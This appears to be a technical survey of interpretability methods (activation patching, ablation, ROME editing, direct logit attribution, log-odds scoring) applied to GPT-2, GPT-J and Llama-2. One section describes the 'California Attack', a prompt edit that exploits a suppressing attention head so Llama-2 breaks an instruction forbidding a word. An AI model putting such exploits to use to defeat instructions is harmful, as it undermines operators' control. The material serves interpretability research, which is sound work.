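The patch changes the logits by the same amount in both rows, but its effect on the probability is more than 70 times larger in the second row. The log-probability has the opposite bias, because it levels off as the answer approaches certainty. The logit difference and the change in the log-odds, which a later section uses, are the same in both rows.

In factual recall, the score affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of MLP layers at every position in GPT-2 XL, then divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

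| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues' claim that the last subject token is special therefore depends partly on their using probability as the score. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect.

How well probability detects the negative name movers depends on the corruption. When the last mention of the name was replaced, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and head 11.10 was not detected. With noise, the right name had a probability of 0.13 in the corrupted run, which left more room for it to fall, and both negative heads passed the threshold.

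Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the model's next-token probabilities with those of the clean run:

KL = Σ p_clean(t) · log( p_clean(t) / p(t) ), summed over every token t in the vocabulary

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and the patching effect is the amount by which the patch reduces it. Using KL doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and with token replacement it identified the same seven heads in the name-completion task as the logit difference did. But KL counts every change in the output, so a head that raises the logits of all names equally could score highly even though it doesn't affect the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda consider KL reasonable for finding circuits but prefer the logit difference.

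Dividing by a small probability causes a different distortion. To study arithmetic in GPT-J, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used a score that includes the gain in the right answer's probability divided by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very sharp peak this score gives and traced it to the denominator, which is tiny when the numbers are replaced and so magnifies every difference between layers.

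The strongest components can be detected under every choice of corruption and score. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Zhang and Nanda tried two corruptions with each of three scores. The number of heads they detected varied a lot, but heads 3.0 and 3.6 passed the threshold in all six combinations. An earlier study had identified the same two heads as the ones that move the answer to the output.

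### One layer or a window of layers

Patching ten layers together measures their joint effect, so a peak at layer 17 doesn't mean that layer 17 does much by itself. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of each window with the sum of its layers' effects when patched one at a time. With noise and probability, as in the original study, the peak of the joint effect was 1.40 times the peak of the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The MLP layers of GPT-2 XL had only a weak peak at layer 15 when patched one at a time.

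The probability scale could produce some of this gap. When the right answer starts out unlikely, two equal additions to its logit raise the probability by more than twice as much as one. But in most of Zhang and Nanda's combinations of score, corruption and window size, the effect of patching a window exceeded the sum of the single-layer effects by at least 20%, so the scale is unlikely to be the only cause. They suggest two other causes. A window replaces every MLP output within it, so none of those layers can add corrupted information of its own. The layers may also perform a computation together that no single layer can complete, as in the AND gate. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

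### What each kind of ablation leaves behind

Ablation is meant to show how a model performs without a component, but the component's output has to be replaced with something. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or can create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

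| Method | Replacement | What later components receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a vector of zeros | no information about the input, but possibly a value the component never produces |
| Mean ablation | the component's average output over many inputs | what those inputs have in common |
| Resample ablation | its output on another input, drawn at random | details of the wrong input |
| Counterfactual ablation | its output on a matched prompt | everything the two prompts share, plus the details that differ |
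| Gaussian noise | the original output plus noise | a degraded copy of the original |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that harms the predictions least | no information about the particular input |

Li and Janson proposed the last method. They choose the constant a* by gradient descent:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss L( model with the component fixed at a, full model )

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the full model's. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the constant used in optimal ablation. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Optimal ablation also removes everything specific to the input, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing.

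By this measure, most of the damage from zero, resample and mean ablation is spoofing. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. It was 88.9% of the loss under counterfactual ablation, which patches with matched prompts and so seems to do little spoofing on this task. Counterfactual ablation also ranked the components similarly to optimal ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation can replace counterfactual ablation where nobody can construct a matched prompt. However, its constant can still help the model by signaling that a name should come next, though not which name.

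Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with trained constants instead of adding noise. At the end of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For the windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constants. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone.

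The peaks are higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constants to make each restoration work as well as possible, although they tested them on held-out facts. The low values are better evidence, since the middle attention layers recovered almost nothing even with this training.

### Activations that the model never produces

A researcher can also patch just one direction within a component's output instead of the whole vector. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is:

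patched = destination + (p_source − p_destination) · v

Here p is the length of each activation's projection onto v. The aim is to isolate a single feature, such as which name comes first.

Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have the right effect for the wrong reason. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 2 on the source prompt and 0 on the destination prompt, but it has no effect on later parts of the model. The second strongly affects the answer but is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole output from (2, 0) into (0, 0) doesn't change the answer. Copying only the part along the diagonal between the two axes produces (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, so the answer changes. The component seems to carry the feature, although the model wasn't using it for that purpose.

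In GPT-2 small, patching a direction in the layer 8 MLP, trained to switch the answer in the name-completion task, lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output reduced the drop to 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP activation raised the logit difference by 8%. Training could find an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. Similarly, with 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, patching a trained direction often changed the recalled fact, but patching the full MLP activation did almost nothing.

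Makelov and colleagues still recommend patching directions, but at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and with checks beyond a direction's effect on the output. Everything that the earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through the stream, so nothing can bypass a patch there. A direction they trained in the stream after layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the part that the name movers can't read. Patching the whole stream at that point lowered it by 123.6%.

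Patching a whole component avoids this illusion, because the component produced the copied vector on some input. But that vector may never occur alongside the run's other activations when the model runs normally, which Li and Janson count as spoofing.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing the model. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters one weight matrix W in one MLP layer. It takes a vector k that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle, and finds an output v that would make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". Then it replaces W with

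W′ = W + (v − W·k)·bᵀ, where bᵀ·k = 1

so that W′·k = v. The choice of b keeps the effect on other inputs small. The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for the claim that middle MLP layers store facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the edits work better where tracing finds the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited each one at various layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

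Those percentages overstate the case a little. Hase and colleagues found that ROME averaged above 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so within most layers there was hardly any variation for tracing to predict. But they repeated the test with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so there was much more variation to predict, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. It added the most in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

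Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as showing where the model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt. They distinguish this from where changing the weights will alter the answer. On this reading, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, limited to the middle layers.

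Patching one direction in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output at that token, and a rank-one edit can add the same vector. Makelov and colleagues prove that such an edit exists for every patch of this kind, and in their experiments the edits and patches had nearly the same effect on the model's answers. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by using a direction that affects the answer but is normally inactive.

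Some researchers have continued to use tracing to choose which layers to edit, despite these results. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tests ROME and three later editing methods, and describes ROME's successors as still relying on causal tracing. The study traced 100 prompts in its own two-layer model, found higher scores for the first MLP layer and edited that layer. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that trying the edit at each layer would have been a better way to choose.

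## Suppressing a forbidden word in Llama-2: patching direct contributions only

A chat model sometimes has to withhold a word that it would otherwise say. Wang and colleagues (the Llama-2 group) studied a small case where the model can recall a fact but its instructions forbid the answer. They first tried an instruction-tuned GPT-2 XL, but its results were unreliable. They then used the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

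### Two prompts that forbid different words

Every prompt tells the model to answer truthfully in a single word and never to say one forbidden word. The prompt ends with an unfinished fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Each fact appears in two prompts.

| Prompt | Forbidden word | Answer if the model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Competing | "California" | anything else |
| Non-competing | a wrong answer, such as "floor" | "California" |

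Both prompts ask the same question and forbid a word, so a component that only recalls where the bridge is should produce similar output in both runs. But the prompt that forbids "California" is also the only one that contains it, so a head that suppresses any word that has already appeared would look like a head that enforces the prohibition.

Wang and colleagues kept only the facts that the model completes correctly when the right answer is allowed, and where forbidding that answer has a significant effect. On these facts, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Even a cut this large doesn't always stop the model from saying the word. The odds are p/(1 − p), so cutting them by a factor of exactly 1,000 would lower a probability of 99% to 9%, but one of 99.9% only to 50%.

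The first filter is hard to avoid, because a model can't suppress an answer that it doesn't know. The second selects for the effect under study. The factor of 1,000 therefore describes cases chosen for strong suppression and doesn't measure how well Llama-2 obeys the instruction. The dataset also can't show what goes wrong inside the model when the instruction fails, because the second filter removes the clearest failures.

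### Swapping one contribution out of 1,057

Whatever the 7B model does to suppress "California" has to reach the output through the 1,057 vectors, r₁ to r₁₀₅₇, that make up the final residual stream at the last position. To score component i, the researchers swap its vector and leave the other 1,056 as they were:

importance of i = average of [ LO( r_i(competing) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(non-competing) ) − LO( Σ_j r_j(non-competing) ) ]

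LO applies the model's last steps (normalisation, unembedding and softmax) to the sum and returns the log-odds of the right answer. The average runs over all pairs of prompts. A component that suppresses the answer gets a negative score, and a score of −2 means swapping in its vector divides the odds by e², or about 7.4. The competing prompt is the clean one because suppression is the behaviour under study, so this patching is a form of denoising.

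Two runs per pair supply all the vectors. The rest is arithmetic on the final sum, with no layers to recompute, so the sweep takes far less compute than an ordinary one. The method is a special case of path patching in which the receiver is the final residual stream and both the heads and the MLPs stay frozen. In the name-completion study, the MLPs were recomputed instead of frozen.

Wang and colleagues leave out indirect effects so that the scores can be added like independent pieces of evidence, with none counted twice. Normalisation and softmax act on the whole sum, so the scores still might not add up, and the researchers tested separately whether they do.

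### Thirty-five components

The researchers then ranked the components by importance and swapped them in together, starting with the strongest suppressors. In the 7B model, swapping the top 35 components (28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers) lowered the log-odds as much as swapping all 1,057. An early analysis by one of the researchers attributed about 80% of the effect to the top 15.

| Model | Components needed, early versions | Components needed, final version |
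|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41 | 35 |
| 13B | 37 | 36 |
| 70B | 38 | 34 |

The exact counts are not very stable, since Wang and colleagues first published 41 for the 7B model. Late in the project, they also discovered that their software library had converted the Llama-2 models incorrectly. They had missed the fault because the converted models still wrote coherent text, but rerunning the analysis with corrected code gave essentially the same results. Across versions, the number of components needed barely changes with model size. The 70B model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,201 components by the same count, so the share needed falls from about 3.3% in the 7B model to 0.7% in the 70B model.

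It takes 35 components to match the full model's net suppression, but more than 35 suppress the word. If the researchers continue down the ranking, the suppression first exceeds that of the full model and then drops back, because the components at the bottom raise the forbidden word. Suppose the suppressing components lower the log-odds by 10 in total and the others raise them by 3, for a net effect of −7. The strongest suppressors reach −7 on their own, and the weaker ones add another −3. The count of 35 therefore depends on how much the remaining components cancel each other out.

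The researchers called the components that raise the forbidden word "Waluigi components", after an informal hypothesis that training a model towards one behaviour makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. A sceptical commenter on their write-up pointed to the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that such components might only adjust the model's confidence, for instance by raising a probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, and be unable to make the forbidden answer likely.

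### What the direct scores miss

Direct-only patching finds the components that write the suppression into the output, but not those that determine which word to suppress. If an early head marks "California" as forbidden and later heads act on that mark, the early head scores near zero even if the behaviour depends heavily on it. Applied to the name-completion circuit, the method would find the name movers and negative name movers but miss the S-inhibition heads, whose removal did the most damage there.

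The patching also covers only the last position. Anything the model computes at the word "California" can affect the answer only when an attention head carries it to that position, and the method then attributes the effect to that head.

For the same reason, the 35 components are not a circuit that could run by itself. Their saved vectors come from a run in which the whole model had already read the prohibition. A ranking can perform very differently when the rest of the model is not intact. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, also scored components one at a time, but then restored them in order of score while everything else stayed patched. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and a faithful circuit needed almost all the components, probably because each restored component still received patched inputs from the others.

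### The heads that write the suppression

Wang and colleagues looked at the most important heads and set the seven MLP layers aside because there was little earlier work on reverse-engineering them. The heads attend from the last position to the forbidden word and lower its logit. Their attention depends on earlier layers, which gradually add the necessary information to the query at the last position and the key at the forbidden word.

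Exchanging the queries between the competing and non-competing runs did not change the heads' attention, although the researchers had expected the query to depend on the prohibition. Changing the position information in the key had no effect either. But the heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer to the question. These findings are consistent with the query carrying the recalled answer. Both prompts are about the Golden Gate Bridge, so the query could contain something like "California" in either run, and it would match the key wherever that word occurs. This would make the heads similar to the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small, although the researchers also found heads with a fixed bias toward certain words, such as the names of countries.

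Beyond this, the heads had little in common. They differed in where they attended and what they wrote, and none of the strongest ones reliably suppressed the forbidden word on its own.

The researchers exploited one of the suppressing heads' flaws in what they called the California Attack. They searched for the words these heads attend to most and found that the top head attends strongly to "California". Then they took a prompt that forbids only "floor" and changed "assistant" to "assistant from California". The probability of "California" dropped to 18%, and the model answered "San Francisco". Ablating the top suppressing head alone made "California" the first choice again, which is good evidence that this head causes the error. A similar prompt worked on the 13B model, but the researchers found none for the 70B model, where they searched less thoroughly.

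### Whether the behaviour has a simple explanation

The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the suppression. Their pessimistic explanation was that word suppression in Llama-2 might be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it by any method much shorter than running the model. An explanation would have to account for cases like the California Attack, which is erratic. The same prompt produced "Bay" instead of "San Francisco" on a commercial hosting service, and some variants don't work at all.

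A commenter objected that the attack was evidence of a successful explanation, because the researchers had studied the heads, found a faulty rule, and used it to predict an error that the model then made. The researchers agreed that their analysis had led them to the attack, and said the disagreement was over what "understanding" means. They said they had achieved it in the sense of predicting some non-trivial behaviour. But if it means always predicting the model's most likely next word, they doubted that the rules for when the attack works would fit into a 100-page paper.

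The available evidence favors the commenter. Failing to find a simple account is weak evidence that none exists, and direct-only patching is poorly suited to finding one. Thirty-five dissimilar components at the output could all depend on a few earlier ones that identify the forbidden word, and these earlier components would score near zero. The 70B model is another reason for doubt. It needs about as many components as the 7B, but the researchers found no attack on it, and they suggest that larger models may use cleaner mechanisms.

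### Direct logit attribution

An older and more common method also measures what each component writes into the output. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's vector by the unembedding vector of one token, w_t:

attribution of component i to token t = (w_t · r_i) / s

Here s is the scale the final normalisation used in the actual run. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as an extension of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict at that point.

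Attribution uses only one run, so it measures everything a component contributes to the token, while direct-only patching measures only how that contribution changes between two prompts. Suppose an MLP layer adds 10 to the logit of "California" when the word is allowed and 7 when it is forbidden. Its attribution is positive in both runs, so it seems to promote the word. Direct-only patching classifies it as a suppressor, because swapping in its vector from the run where the word is forbidden lowers the logit by about 3.

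The method can also divide a head's contribution among the positions it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to measure how much of a token's logit comes from each of two parts of the prompt, ignoring normalisation. In the forbidden-word task, the same calculation could separate a head's output into the part that comes from attending to "California" and the part that comes from attending to other words.

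Because the scale s stays fixed, the attributions add up exactly to the token's logit, apart from constant terms in some models. But removing a component would change s, and with it every other contribution. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 20, one head contributes 1 of that, and removing the head shrinks s by 2%. The attribution is 1, but the logit after removal is 19/0.98, or about 19.4, so the true direct effect is about 0.6. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small and found that it averaged 49% of the true effect's size. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalisation.

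The study scored the logit of a single token, where attribution's error from ignoring the change in normalisation is largest. The error is smaller for a logit difference. Suppose a head supplies 1 of a logit difference of 3, and removing it shrinks the normalisation factor to 0.98 of its original value. The remaining difference is 2/0.98, or about 2.04, so the head's actual effect is 0.96. Attribution gives 1, which is off by only about 4%. Direct-only patching recalculates the normalisation after each swap, so it avoids this error with any score.

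Both methods can also mislead because later heads may cancel what an earlier head writes. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer transformer in which six heads in the third layer remove about 90% of what one head in the first layer writes. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the early head's attribution favours "bottom" over "top". This attribution hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose the word.

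Direct-only patching would give this head a score near zero because the head's output is nearly the same on every prompt. For a head whose output varies, the method would hold the cancelling heads fixed and measure an effect that they would normally remove. Janiak and colleagues recommend using activation patching alongside attribution.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses ablation and projection to find heads that lower the score of a repeated name. The researchers ablated each head in turn in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and selected the head in each model whose removal most weakened the preference for the right name. They then used projection to measure each selected head's direct contribution to the repeated name's score, which was negative in all three models (−6.22, −2.10 and −7.27). The ablation shows that the model depends on the head, and the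 projection shows that at least part of the effect is direct.

### Later work on forbidden words

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied nearly the same task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and included cases where the model used the forbidden word. The model had to give one-word answers to 2,500 prompts, with or without an instruction not to use the expected word. With the instruction, it still used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%.

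The next table compares successes and failures among the prompts with the highest starting probabilities. The contributions are direct logit attributions for the last layer, with the instruction present.

| | Model obeyed | Model disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability with the instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Contribution of attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
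| Contribution of the MLP | +9.7 | +12.4 |

The larger difference is in the MLP, which the Llama-2 study left unexamined. The positive MLP values don't contradict the seven suppressing MLPs in Llama-2, because attribution measures the total contribution and patching measures the change. The studies also contrast different prompts. Rana's second prompt contains no prohibition, so the comparison can't separate the effect of forbidding a particular word from the effect of forbidding anything.

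Rana also used activation patching, replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from the run without the instruction. Where the model had obeyed, patching after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. That result is guaranteed because no layers follow, so the patch restores the other run's answer. Patching two layers before the end raised the probability by at most 0.07, although it removed all trace of the instruction from the stream at that position. The last two layers must have drawn on the instruction from other positions and restored most of the suppression. These figures come from a revised version, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding several errors, including a patching routine that carried over changes from earlier patches.

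*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) enforces such instructions without identifying the components involved. It derives a vector from prompts that forbid a word and uses it to steer the model's activations. In one example, steering keeps the word out of an answer where the written instruction had failed.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether forbidding a concept removes it from the model's activations or only from its answers. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and could still detect the concept when the model had avoided naming it. This is partly because the instruction itself names the concept, but they got similar results when the prompt only described it. Average attention to the concept was slightly lower when the prompt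 forbade it than when the prompt simply mentioned it. A few heads in the middle layers, most clearly head 4 in layer 14, attended to it more when it was forbidden. These heads may work like the suppressing heads in Llama-2, but Ramnauth and Scassellati measured only where they attend and did not patch them to see whether they make the forbidden word less likely.

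## Log-odds and log Bayes factors: the forbidden word and a chess network

Computing a logit difference requires a specific wrong answer to subtract, and the forbidden-word task has none, because a model that must not say "California" can say anything else. In the Llama-2 study, Wang and colleagues instead scored their patches by log-odds, which compare one answer with all the others combined. Log-odds also suit chess, where most positions allow many legal moves, and a study of a chess network used them to look for signs that the network considers future moves.

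### Definition and units

The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of that:

log-odds(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, with no limit in either direction. The log Bayes factor between two probabilities is the difference between their log-odds:

log Bayes factor = log-odds(p₂) − log-odds(p₁)

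A log Bayes factor is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a change of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. With base-10 logarithms, a change of 1 multiplies the odds by 10 and equals about 2.30 nats. A tenth of a base-10 unit is a deciban.

Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because this measure is sensitive to changes in probability near 0 and 1. They give the example of a patch that raises an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9999%.

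| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability (nats) | −0.01 | −0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds (nats) | 4.60 | 13.82 | 9.22 |
| Log-odds (base 10) | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 |

The patch hardly shows up in the first two scores. But the chance of any other answer has fallen from one in a hundred to one in a million, so the activations must have changed a lot.

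Forbidding the right answer lowered its base-10 log-odds by an average of 3.06 in the 7B model, 4.26 in the 13B and 3.78 in the 70B. These averages correspond to cutting the odds by factors of about 1,100, 18,000 and 6,000. Because averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean of the factors, a few prompts with enormous factors can't dominate the result. The dataset's filter keeps only facts where the prohibition cuts the odds at least a hundredfold, so the minimum drop is 2 on this scale.

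### Raising a single logit

Log-odds have a simple relation to logits. Let x_a be the logit of answer a, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Softmax gives

p_a = exp(x_a) / (exp(x_a) + S) and 1 − p_a = S / (exp(x_a) + S)

Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator and leaves odds of exp(x_a)/S, so

log-odds of a = x_a − log S

S doesn't contain x_a, so if a patch raises x_a by c and leaves every other logit unchanged, the log-odds rise by exactly c nats, whatever the probability was before. Wang and colleagues prove this.

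The logit difference is x_a − x_b for one chosen rival b. Log-odds instead subtract log S from x_a, and log S depends on every rival but mostly on those with the highest logits. If the model has only two possible answers, the two scores are identical.

Suppose a patch changes three logits as follows, in a vocabulary with no other words.

| | California | San Francisco | Bay | log S | Log-odds of California |
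|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| After | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.13 | −2.13 |

The log-odds of "California" fall by 3.81, which lowers its probability from 84% to 11%. Its own logit falls by 3, and log S rises by 0.81. The logit difference falls by 4 against "San Francisco" and by 3 against "Bay". The change in log-odds always lies between the smallest and largest changes in logit difference. Here it is closer to the change for "San Francisco" because that token already had a higher logit than "Bay".

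The logit difference is the better choice when the task has two competing answers, as in the name-completion task. It is also linear in the logits, which makes contributions easier to add up.

Log-odds are better than a logit difference when the main competing answer varies from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues found that a model forbidden to give the right answer usually gives its next-ranked answer that isn't a near copy. If the ranking is "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", the model outputs "Tennis". No single competing answer would suit the whole dataset, and sometimes the new answer isn't the right kind of answer. When the researchers tried the California Attack on the 13B model, its top answer became "Sure thing!". A logit difference between "California" and "Florida" could miss that change, while log-odds include it.

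Log-odds instead require deciding which tokens count as the answer. Wang and colleagues counted every upper-case and lower-case variant. Otherwise, a patch that moved probability from "Football" to "football" would look like suppression.

### A patch as a piece of evidence

The name "Bayes factor" comes from Bayes' rule. Let E be an event with prior probability p. Some news X has probability a if E is true and b if it is false. After the news, the probability of E is

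p·a / ( p·a + (1 − p)·b )

The probability that E is false has the same denominator, with (1 − p)·b on top. Dividing one by the other gives new odds of p·a / ((1 − p)·b), and taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(a/b)

News that is ten times as likely if E is true as if E is false adds 1 to the base-10 log-odds of E, whatever the prior was. I. J. Good's 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* is the usual reference for treating this increase, the log Bayes factor, as the weight of evidence. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko later used it to explain classifiers' predictions, by measuring how much the log-odds of a class change when the classifier loses one input feature.

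Two pieces of news don't always add. Their joint factor is

P(X₁ and X₂, if E is true) / P(X₁ and X₂, if E is false)

This equals the product of the two separate factors if X₁ and X₂ are independent given that E is true and also given that E is false. Suppose two newspapers report an event, and each report is ten times as likely if the event happened. If their reporters worked separately, the two reports multiply the odds of the event by 100. If the second paper copied the first, they multiply the odds by only 10, because the second report adds no evidence.

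The terms can still be added in the second case, but the second must be the weight of X₂ given X₁. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses a language model to update a forecast as news arrives, likewise notes that an exact update over a longer sequence must condition on the whole history or on a summary that preserves all the relevant information.

Wang and colleagues apply this reading to Llama-2's components. If the model combined evidence from them using Bayes' rule, a component's patching score would be the weight of changing its evidence from "a wrong answer is forbidden" to "the right answer is forbidden". This is why they patch only direct contributions.

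The analogy is also limited when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose each component's contribution to a word's logit is the log-probability of some evidence given that word, and the pieces of evidence are independent given any particular word. Then softmax is exactly Bayes' rule, and the weights add for every pair of words. But they don't generally add for "California" against everything else, because "not California" is a mixture of "San Francisco", "Bay" and thousands of other words, and each piece of evidence changes the proportions of the mixture. By this argument, the Bayesian reading fits the logit difference better than log-odds. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also compares answers in pairs, because the set of all alternatives is infinite.

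### Testing whether the scores add up

Wang and colleagues tested whether the components' effects add up. They swapped in the top k components from their ranking of suppressors, compared the joint effect with the sum of the k separate scores, and plotted both as curves. If the components were independent, the curves would coincide.

In all three models, the components together suppress the forbidden word more strongly than the sum of their separate scores predicts. The curves are close when k is small, and they stay closer in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B. Weaker suppression can't explain the closer match, since the total effect is larger in both of the bigger models and takes about the same number of components to produce.

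Direct-only patching holds every other component's output fixed, so the gap can't come from one component changing another. It must come from the last steps of the model. Let R be the final residual stream in the run where the right answer is allowed, and let dᵢ be the change in component i's vector between the two runs. After swapping a set K of components, the logit of token t is

x_t = w_t · (R + sum of dᵢ over K) / s_K

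Here w_t is the token's unembedding vector, including any fixed weights in the normalisation, and s_K is the scale that the normalisation divides by. If s_K were constant, each swap would add a fixed amount to every logit, and a logit difference would be exactly additive. Log-odds would still not be, because they subtract log S, which is not linear in the logits. The two sources of the gap are therefore the changing scale and the log-sum. (Averaging over prompts adds nothing to the gap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.)

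The log-sum can increase or decrease the gap. The next table starts from the logits 4, 2 and 1 again and keeps the scale fixed.

| Patch | Logits of California, San Francisco, Bay | Change in log-odds of California |
|---|---|---|
| One component raises "Bay" by 2 | 4, 2, 3 | −1.00 |
| Two components each raise "Bay" by 2 | 4, 2, 5 | −2.74 |
| One component raises "San Francisco" by 2 | 4, 4, 1 | −1.74 |
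| One raises "San Francisco" by 2, another raises "Bay" by 2 | 4, 4, 3 | −2.00 |

Two components that raise the same rival do more together than separately (−2.74 against a sum of −2.00). The first makes "Bay" the strongest rival, so the second has nearly its full effect. Components that raise different rivals do less together than separately (−2.00 against a sum of −2.74). When two components lower the same rivals, their joint effect on "California" is also more negative than the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues think the suppressing heads lower the right answer along with similar words such as "Futbol". If so, the log-sum would push the gap in the direction they observed.

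Changes in the normalisation scale can also make the joint effect of two swaps larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose "California" leads a single rival by 4, the scale is 1, and each of two component swaps lowers the lead by 3 before normalisation. If each swap also reduces the scale by 0.1, the separate effects sum to −5.78 and the joint effect is −6.50. If each swap instead increases the scale by 0.1, the separate effects sum to −6.18 and the joint effect is −5.67.

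Wang and colleagues report only the total gap, but two more runs of the test would separate the contributions of the log-sum and the normalisation. One run would freeze the normalisation scale, leaving only the log-sum's contribution. The other would score by a logit difference, which cancels the log-sum and leaves only the contribution of the normalisation.

Both sources arise from interactions between components, which may explain why the curves start close together. Five components form 10 pairs and 35 form 595, so small pairwise corrections can add up faster than the effects of single components.

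Scores do add exactly if each one is the extra effect of a patch after all the earlier ones. For example, after the California Attack had made the 7B model avoid the word, the researchers copied activations from the original run back in, a few components at a time. The log-odds here are calculated from their published probabilities.

| Step | Probability of "California" | Log-odds (nats) | Change in log-odds |
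|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.3% | 3.26 | |
| "from California" inserted | 17.7% | −1.54 | −4.80 |
| Top suppressing head restored | 37.3% | −0.52 | +1.02 |
| Next two heads also restored | 59.9% | 0.40 | +0.92 |
| Top four MLP layers also restored | 94.3% | 2.81 | +2.40 |

The second and third heads together matter more than the first when measured by probability (22.6 points against 19.6), but slightly less when measured by log-odds. The four MLP layers recover the most by either measure. These scores are for one particular order, though, and the MLP layers might recover more or less if they came first.

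### Additive evidence in the prompt

Other researchers have tested whether language models combine pieces of evidence in the prompt by adding weights. Their results bear on the idea that the model is Bayesian, but they don't show how individual components combine.

The closest to patching is a study by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions. They also steered the model by adding m times a fixed vector to its activations. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that matches the persona, after N examples, is

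log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

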